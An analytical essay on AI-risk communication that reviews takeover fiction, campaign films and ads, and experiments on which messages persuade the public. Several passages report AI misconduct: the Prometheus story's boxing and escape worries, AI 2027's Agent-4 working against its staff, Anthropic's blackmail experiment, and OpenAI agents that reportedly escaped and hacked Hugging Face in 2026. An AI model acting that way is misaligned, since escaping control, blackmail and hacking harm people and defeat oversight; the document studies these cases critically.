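Tegmark's story about Prometheus, which opens *Life 3.0*, gives more detail on how software could gain power. In the version Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, a secret group called the Omega Team starts Prometheus on a Friday morning and has it redesign itself all day. That night it begins doing small paid jobs, such as transcribing recordings, on a website where companies hire people for such tasks. Each dollar spent on computing brings in more than two, and the team doubles its money every eight hours until it earns about a million dollars a day.

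The company then moves into animated films rather than computer games, because games run on customers' computers and the team fears that Prometheus could hide something in the code and escape onto the internet. Films lead to news channels, inventions and election campaigns. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world earned about 4 per cent of all income, so the company could double their incomes with another 4 per cent of that total and win their votes.

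The story successfully replaces the armed robot with something readers recognise. Almost every step is an ordinary business decision, and the machine needs no body. The story also explains "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel. Most importantly, it separates the danger of an AI escaping from the danger of people misusing it, because in the excerpt the people who control the machine take over the world without it ever breaking free.

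The plan in Tegmark's story meets no real obstacles. No rival laboratory is close behind, no employee talks to a journalist and the films keep succeeding. If the plan has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰), although the extra detail makes it feel more convincing. Tegmark could reply that a superintelligence would try another route when one failed, so a takeover by some route is more likely than a takeover by this one.

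Impett calls the tale "Asimov-esque", after the science-fiction writer. The Omegas' caution has turned out to be its least realistic part. They refuse to let Prometheus access the internet, while real companies sell systems that can browse it.

### Killer drones on film

Russell wanted a film because his attempts to explain his concerns about autonomous weapons had failed. In an interview with Crowder (2017), he described a meeting about the weapons with a very senior American defence official. The official told him "with a straight face" that experts had ruled out any risk of the weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, which was not what worried Russell. He wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and FLI paid for the film.

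The film "Slaughterbots" lasts less than eight minutes. The head of an arms company shows off a tiny drone on stage that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge. It blows open a dummy's skull. Terrorists then get hold of the weapons and carry out mass killings. All the drones are computer-generated, including the one in the man's palm.

The film shows clearly that autonomous weapons can kill at any scale. Every rifle needs a soldier to fire it, but the same software can control any number of weapons. Russell thought the weapons wouldn't even need to be very reliable, since 10,000 drones that worked only 50 per cent of the time would still kill 5,000 people.

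Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on its autonomous weapons policy, wrote the best-known reply, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), on the website of his think tank, CNAS. He says the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he found in the film: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments can't keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch huge coordinated attacks.

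Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against large swarms. He and Scharre disagreed less about terrorists than it seemed. Russell agreed that a group making a few dozen drones might as well pilot them by hand, so a massacre like the film's depends on somebody mass-producing autonomous ones. He thought a treaty could prevent mass production, just as the chemical weapons treaty keeps large quantities of poison gas off the market even though the recipes are easy to find. Scharre objected partly because he thought states would not build such weapons anyway.

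Events have supported parts of each position. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, noted that attackers had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks, but doubted that non-state groups could cause mass destruction. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) answered the charge that the first film was unrealistic by pointing out that armies had since used such weapons in battle. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Russia, according to President Putin, made 1.5 million drones in a year. Mass production now looks plausible, but human pilots still control many of these weapons, and armies are using them against each other.

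FLI had complained about evil-looking robots on its myths page but later paid for this film about killer robots. The film is consistent with that complaint because its drones follow human orders and its villains are human, though viewers may not remember that distinction.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story with predictions that readers can check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, wrote it with several colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over more and more AI research while China tries to catch up. After staff catch a system called Agent-4 working against them, the story has two possible endings. In one the company slows down, and in the other it keeps racing and AI kills nearly everyone.

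The dates help readers see how automated research could speed up everything after it, and they let critics say exactly where they disagree. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a post about the reactions, reports that the team invited sceptics to bet against it. One bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028.

But a single storyline cannot show delays well. The team gave the example of three possible shocks, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. Each will probably not happen, so the most likely story includes none of them. If they are independent, however, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one happens (1 − 0.7³). The team's own median dates were therefore later than those in its story, and anyone who read only the story would think the team expected everything sooner than it did.

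Steve Newman, one of the critics the team answered, doubted that AI could speed up research about 250-fold, because if even 1 per cent of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than 100 times faster. The team endorsed the reply that a system better than the best researchers at every task would leave no work for slower humans to do, although a shortage of computing power might still limit the speedup.

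Readers also drew different lessons from AI 2027. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complains that people broadly read the story as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI, and cites an interview in which Vice-President JD Vance indicated that he had read it. The story presents the race as the danger, but people who read it this way could take it as a reason to race.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared the scenario with events a year later. The forecasting company had contributed its own, slower forecasts to the original project and found the scenario far-fetched, but by April 2026 it saw an unnerving number of parallels. The Pentagon had signed contracts with leading laboratories, an AI system had become expert at hacking as a by-product of learning to write code, and Anthropic had withheld that system from the public. Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman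 coder had slipped to late 2029 by January, then moved about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch moved its own median from 2032 to 2031.

People notice details that match a story more easily than those that don't, and FutureSearch acknowledged that it couldn't count how many of the scenario's details were right. It also noted that China had played a much smaller part than in the scenario. Still, FutureSearch had earlier thought that events in the scenario happened too fast, and it moved closer to the scenario's view.

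The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presented it as a proposal, not a prediction. He may have done so because many people had taken the previous scenario as advice.

### "Everyone dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sum up their case in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tegmark's Omega Team built Prometheus because they were convinced that someone less idealistic would otherwise do it first, and the heads of real AI companies have reasoned in the same way. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, "anyone" includes builders with good intentions, so nobody can win such a race.

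The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition and a probability. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim about superintelligence that people build with anything like today's methods and understanding, so their argument allows that a safe one could be built later. The title also sounds certain, but someone who thinks the chance of everyone dying is 10 per cent could want the same prohibition as Yudkowsky without believing the title.

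Blunt language gets attention. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade, told a gathering in Berkeley that nobody outside the field understands terms such as "recursive self-improvement". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, people in bars and airports wanted to hear more once he started telling them "I think we might all die". Messinger and Floyd (2026), who make a popular video series, also became blunter. In *New Video*, they announced a film based on the book and explained that their earlier work had been "circling around the central message".

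The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, and think that such forecasts overestimate today's technology. The charge of overestimation has weakened as the technology has improved. The claim about scientific support covers only imminent danger, and many of the researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite saw a serious risk from AI that outperforms people at everything.

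Some critics think the language itself is dangerous. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, which is weak evidence that the book led to the attack. But a person who believes a company is about to kill everyone has an obvious motive to stop it by any means, so people who publish such warnings have good reason to oppose violence explicitly.

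### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, donors who worried about existential risk spent most of their money persuading elites. Many campaigners now pay people who already have an audience. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. FLI has funded 30 projects through a "media accelerator", with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported established creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of what they made was about AI's effect on society.

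80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, makes longer films of its own. Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reports 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing for its film of *AI 2027*. A film about the "MechaHitler" episode, in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours. The film about an imagined future was therefore viewed about three times as often as the one about a real incident, but the average view of each lasted about nine minutes.

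| Work | Reported audience | When counted |
|---|---|---|
| "Slaughterbots" | Over 70 million views | November 2021 |
| 80,000 Hours' film of *AI 2027* | Over 10 million views | March 2026 |
| A YouTube video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment | 10 million views | April 2026 |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk | 5.8 million views | April 2026 |
| SciShow episode sponsored by ControlAI | 1.8 million views | April 2026 |
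| *AI 2027* website | Almost 1 million visitors | Its first few weeks, in 2025 |

The makers supplied most of these figures, including FLI's total for "Slaughterbots", though Scharre had already put that total above 2 million in an article published within weeks of the film's release. A view can last a few seconds, and one person can account for several views.

The video on the blackmail experiment shows how competition for viewers can distort a message. Drew Spartz, who made it, says it flopped at first. It took off after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper. He defends the change by saying the detail was real. But the title emphasised a minor finding, much as the newspapers on FLI's myths page had done with Hawking. ControlAI has sponsored a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

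Another worry is that viewers will take a sponsored message for the presenter's own opinion. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, said he wanted his audience to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with both a co-author of the book and critics of AI hype. He leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. This gives some reassurance about his independence. It also shows that even someone who presents a warning may not believe it, so a million views don't mean that a million people were persuaded.

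### Two paths

In its more recent campaigns, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks people to choose a direction. The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes "a fork in the road" between companies racing to replace people and controllable tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential". FLI's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), a web page for the New Orleans meeting, credits FLI with writing this preamble, so the central contrast did not come from negotiations between the coalition's members.

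Describing AI as a choice between two paths gives readers something to do, which a prediction of doom does not. It also presents safer AI as a kind of progress, and lets different groups decide whom to blame. The campaign group Ekō uses the same slogan in *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), but aims it at billionaires such as Musk and Altman, whom it accuses of treating the world as a laboratory.

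In practice the paths overlap, because one tool can both amplify workers and replace them. Suppose an agency employs ten translators and AI lets each do twice as much. If the amount of work stays the same, the agency needs only five. Those five have more powerful tools, but the other five have lost their jobs, and the engineer who built the software may not know which path she was on. The fork also leaves out work that people would be happy to hand over to AI.

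An advertising campaign called Protect What's Human brought the contrast to television in February 2026. The campaign was to spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) puts North Carolina's share at $1.2 million, or roughly 11 cents per resident.

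The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show children on bicycles, carpenters cutting wood, and farmers running their hands over wheat. One narrator says that "our hands built America", and another asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

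This choice of subject fits what people worry about. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships. But the script's claim that earlier tools never replaced the people who held them is doubtful, because combine harvesters replaced most of the people who used to cut that wheat. It would be more accurate, though harder to fit into 60 seconds, to say that earlier machines replaced some workers while new jobs appeared elsewhere, and that AI might take the new jobs too.

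The slogan doesn't specify a law. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's head, was more precise in his interview with Cardinal & Pine. He wanted outside testing before companies release AI systems, as regulators require for drugs, and called this the "bare minimum". He also said people had "a year or two to get a handle on things". He admitted it sounded alarmist to say that companies design AI to replace people, but insisted that this "has not happened by accident". FLI responds to the charge of being against technology by calling the campaign "pro-human". That slogan is hard to oppose, but it doesn't specify which technologies a pro-human person should accept.

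### Do the warnings advertise AI?

Some critics suspect that frightening people about AI helps the companies that make it, because a chatbot that might end civilisation would have to be very powerful, and that could attract customers or investors. Campaigners also take some of their material from the industry. At the Berkeley gathering, panellists advised creators to look for ideas in research papers, including those by the companies they hoped to see regulated.

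Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help the laboratories. But he conceded that many of them risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. FLI is harder to accuse of this, since it wants to prohibit the product that the leading companies are trying to build. Meta and OpenAI have also backed political groups that attack "doomers", which suggests that they do not see the warnings as free advertising.

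Those groups make the narrower accusation that the warnings promote rules that would favour Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Dustin Moskovitz, another large donor to AI safety. This is a conflict of interest, and viewers of a sponsored video would have reason to want to know about it. But the conflict doesn't make the warnings false, and a prohibition on superintelligence would also bind Anthropic.

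Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability. She thinks spending by both camps has polarised the subject, so that politicians either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while the technology's effects on civil rights get too little attention. The best-known stories and films do little to draw attention to those effects, since they are about takeovers, massacres and extinction.

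## Which ways of talking about AI change what people think?

Researchers can test whether a message changes people's minds by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. Such experiments have found that reading about the dangers of AI makes people more pessimistic about it, at least for a few minutes afterwards. They have found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. But when researchers compare how likely different messages are to make people act, warnings about extinction come last, well behind those about jobs. In 2026 an incident at OpenAI gave campaigners a more convincing story, although national polls show little sign that it changed public opinion.

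### Belief, concern, salience and action

A message about AI can change at least four things: what people believe, how much they worry, how important they think AI is compared with other problems, and whether they act. A nurse who reads that AI could cause human extinction might believe it without worrying much, as most people do with the risk from asteroids. She might worry, but think that her rent and hospital waiting lists matter more. Even if she thought AI was the most important problem in the country, she might never write to a politician about it.

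| Outcome | A question that measures it |
|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? |
| Concern | How worried are you about that? |
| Salience | Which problems facing the country matter most? |
| Action | Did this person sign the petition? |

People who disagree with a statement about a risk may still believe the risk is real but think other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction from AI and 26 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36 per cent, was that other priorities, such as climate change, were more important.

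Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners most need to change AI's salience, meaning how high voters rank it among other issues. When voters rank an issue low, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens to it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the researchers work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

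### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement feared that talk of future catastrophe would distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each person in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

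The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

Only the second experiment gave any real hint of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would produce about three false positives at the usual 5 per cent threshold. After they corrected for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures for that experiment imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is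 unlikely.

So the headlines did not noticeably distract readers, at least straight away. But people filling in a survey can rate every danger highly, while a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, similarly argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Merve Hickok's complaint that politicians neglect civil rights is about this second kind of distraction. Testing it would mean counting grants, laws and hours of debate.

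Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article does not give the result. Their published findings are therefore about what people believe, and campaigners can learn little from them about what people will do.

### Alarming articles

Reading a whole article can change people's views more than reading a few headlines. In May 2024, American researchers gave about 850 people a mock news article on the benefits of AI and gave a similar number a parallel article on its risks. Each article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education in roughly 400 words. A control group of 1,330 read only a definition of AI.

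On a seven-point scale, the positive article raised expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. The negative article reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article did not reduce support for regulation. People who read about the risks were also more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the possible problems before releasing more AI, which is close to what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks for.

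The size of these effects is uncertain. The researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. If the three groups started out equal in size, more than a third of those assigned to an article dropped out or failed a check. Those who stayed were probably more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. The articles also listed several dangers together, so the results don't show whether readers reacted to job losses, surveillance or something else.

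### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Many critics worry that anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people (for example, "the model thinks"), makes readers overestimate AI, fear it or trust it too much. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such phrases change readers' views. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

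Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of them got a version with humanlike wording. They read, for example, that nobody fully understands how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do", while the other half read about "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 read unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks and major social harms, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

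Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can also provide evidence that a message had no effect.

The humanlike wording seemed to have very little effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control, blame for harms and AI's overall effect on society. The evidence was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

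The Doomsday packet clearly made readers more negative about AI's impact on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor of 37). Surprisingly, the researchers could not tell whether it also made readers more afraid of losing control of AI.

The first result is more reliable because people answered the same question about society twice. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so some of the change may come from the questions. They also report strong evidence that Doomsday readers used more humanlike language about AI in their own writing. But the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and on the same page they describe a slightly higher one as weak.

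Writers should therefore probably worry more about what an article claims than about whether it uses the verb "thinks". But Hou and colleagues warn that they tested only a single sitting. Reading every day for years that chatbots "think" and "want" might affect people in ways that one session can't show.

Pictures may also matter less than critics expect. FLI complained about newspapers that illustrate stories on AI with armed robots. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, researchers paired hopeful or frightening text with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or with no picture. Readers of the hopeful text supported AI more than readers of the frightening text, but the pictures made no difference.

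A plain definition of AI might help people focus less on it as a conscious being. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the same questions again. The definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, people's answers were closer to what the researchers considered correct, and 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. The two best definitions also made people focus less on AI as a conscious being.

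The pilot's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Everybody read a definition, so the pilot could not show how much people would have improved just by seeing the questions again. One of the nine questions was whether AI is designed to search for patterns in data, and the definitions contained the answer. "Finding patterns" is also a poor description of systems that now write software and carry out long tasks on their own. A reader who learned it might be less likely to think AI is conscious, but more likely to underestimate what it can do.

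### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public lecture at Harvard based on his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

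In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median's rise from 50 to 70 makes the change sound larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median had to either stay at 50 or jump to 70. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject changed their answers most.

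| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about it. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance.

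The audience had chosen to attend a lecture about a book with an alarming title. Even before it began, their median estimate was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, so the 70 per cent doesn't represent opinion at Harvard or in America. The average change of six points may not apply to other people either. Sceptics who would have found the lecture irritating probably stayed at home, and people who had never thought about AI might have changed their views more than this audience did.

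There was also no control group. Few other things could have changed people's minds within an hour or so, so the event probably caused much of the rise, but it is unclear whether the arguments were responsible. Some people may have felt that the speaker or the room expected a higher number, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. To create a control group, the organisers could have offered places by lottery and surveyed those who missed out at the same times as those who attended. A third group could have heard an equally confident speaker argue the opposite, to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the occasion.

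Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. But the study does report the average, the unchanged answers and the experts who moved the other way. It measured belief, confidence and whether people thought AI risk should be a global priority, but not whether anyone acted on it afterwards.

### Three reasons why extinction might not mobilise people

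Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction but think campaigners should mostly talk about something else. They give three psychological reasons.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by dismissing them and holding on to their existing beliefs. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may attract attention and then trigger this response.

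People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it can do tasks that take 1,024 hours, about half a working year. Someone who expects it to keep gaining one hour every six months, as it did in the first six, would predict 11 hours and find a story like *AI 2027* absurd.

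The third reason is that people engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives. Most parents can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people have seen one only in films.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are inferring how these theories apply to AI and have no experiments that test them directly. Existing experiments fit the first theory poorly. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe after reading the extinction headlines, rather than dismissing them. Five headlines may be too mild to frighten anyone, but the Harvard audience heard the blunt version at length and also moved towards it. However, that audience had chosen to attend.

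The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, is also difficult for the theory to explain, because it showed mass death and still influenced the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people knew about Hiroshima and that millions remembered the Second World War. But most Americans in 1983 had been born after that war. If photographs and school lessons were enough to make nuclear war feel real to them, a well-documented AI accident might do the same for AI.

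### Testing what would make people act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. In this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message scores above zero if people pick it as most likely more often than as least likely.

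Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did very well, with similar scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The mental health average was low largely because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist, without which it would have been about zero.

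Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. The results are therefore less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests when it describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics". The theme of weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest people. People may respond to some catastrophic risks more than others, perhaps because weapons are already familiar to them.

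The method also measures only which of two messages is better, not how well either one works. Suppose 30 per cent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 29 per cent after reading about extinction. If nearly everyone thought the jobs message was slightly stronger, the extinction message would score very badly despite losing hardly any signatures. People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they often do badly. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A worried accountant might therefore pick the jobs message in a survey but then take a course rather than sign a petition.

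*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. In March 2026 the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

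The extinction theme came last again, this time in another country and with a better method. But which theme comes first depends partly on which ones are tested, and the American test had no environmental theme. If the researchers scaled the index so that the highest score was 100, it also shows little about the absolute differences between themes. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence of action than a stated intention. But that figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which message led the most people to sign.

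Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people who would be easiest to mobilise. They sorted respondents in the five-country survey into 20 groups by attitude and recommended two that were worried about AI and already politically active. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" feel safer at work but worry about society, including AI decisions in war. A campaign that reached only these groups could look successful because it filled meetings and gathered many signatures, yet not change the minds of people who don't usually attend meetings.

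The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to demand rules on AI, and organisations like theirs could be paid to run the campaigns they recommend, which is a reason to want independent replication. But they worry about extinction themselves, so these interests are no reason to think they rigged the result against messages about it.

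### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 also hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the time, the messaging firm Engagious was testing scripts about AI risk in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In its dial tests, people turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each sentence.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) compares two rounds of tests. In late July, participants heard a script saying they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the incident. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed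 plausible.

Other research on appeals to authority is mixed. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. In the American message test, however, messages about concrete risks to jobs and children did better than appeals to consensus. Conservatives who distrust Silicon Valley also have a reason to discount warnings about AI from people who sell it.

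The dial tests are only suggestive. Engagious gives no sample size or scores, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced the argument that AI makes people "dumber" with one that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. It also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Different people on different evenings might also have reacted differently to the same script. A proper test would randomly give some people the old script and others a copy in which only the incident was new.

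Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, taken before the incident, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction to win support for rules like these. But a ban on superintelligence would mean giving up possible cures and wealth, which people seem unlikely to accept unless they believe the danger is severe.

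### Did the incident move public opinion?

The national polls show no obvious jump in the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast. That share was almost the same in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's September poll, which came two months after the incident. The polls used different questions and samples, so the comparison could hide a modest rise, but a large one would probably have shown up.

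One explanation is that most people missed the news, as the focus group participants had. In that case, incidents and messages shouldn't be treated as alternatives, because the incident persuaded people in August only after a script had told them about it. Another explanation is that most people already wanted AI to slow down, and the incident mainly gave them a better reason.

Politicians heard about the incident sooner. Sanders and Casar cited it when they introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, so its clearest political effect came through people who already followed the subject.

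Trippenbach and colleagues compared worldwide Google searches from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. People who search for regulation don't necessarily support it, but the timing suggests that one family's story led more people to look it up than several years of expert warnings had.

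### Protests against data centres

The largest public mobilisation around AI in 2026 was against data centres and had little to do with extinction or rogue agents. According to the forum post, more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, and their number had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Local opposition blocked or delayed $130 billion of projects in those three months. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to a march in London in February and called the march a major step forward.

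The post takes this as confirmation that extinction is the wrong message. But the protesters also had a much easier target than superintelligence, because a data centre is planned for a particular place, where a local official can refuse permission. In Pennsylvania, 1,800 signatures were enough to stop one. To separate the effect of the message from that of the target, researchers could ask people to oppose the same data centre for different reasons, such as electricity bills in one leaflet and extinction in another.

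Extinction warnings have also worked on politicians. According to the post, ControlAI persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. A small group can do a lot by convincing people in power, but those politicians may have little reason to make AI a priority without pressure from voters.

It is also unclear whether the public has become less worried about losing control of AI. The post cites a Seismic survey in which concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, who also cite Seismic's research, say concern has held steady at around 60 per cent. The figures probably come from different questions. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll were still worried about human survival, so concern had not disappeared.

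### From everyday harms to catastrophic ones

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about children and jobs will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. After a teenager's death, for example, a government might require independent testing before companies release a chatbot. The same inspectors could later test whether a system helps people make weapons or tries to escape. Environmental policy developed similarly, as separate campaigns on air, wildlife and energy gradually came together.

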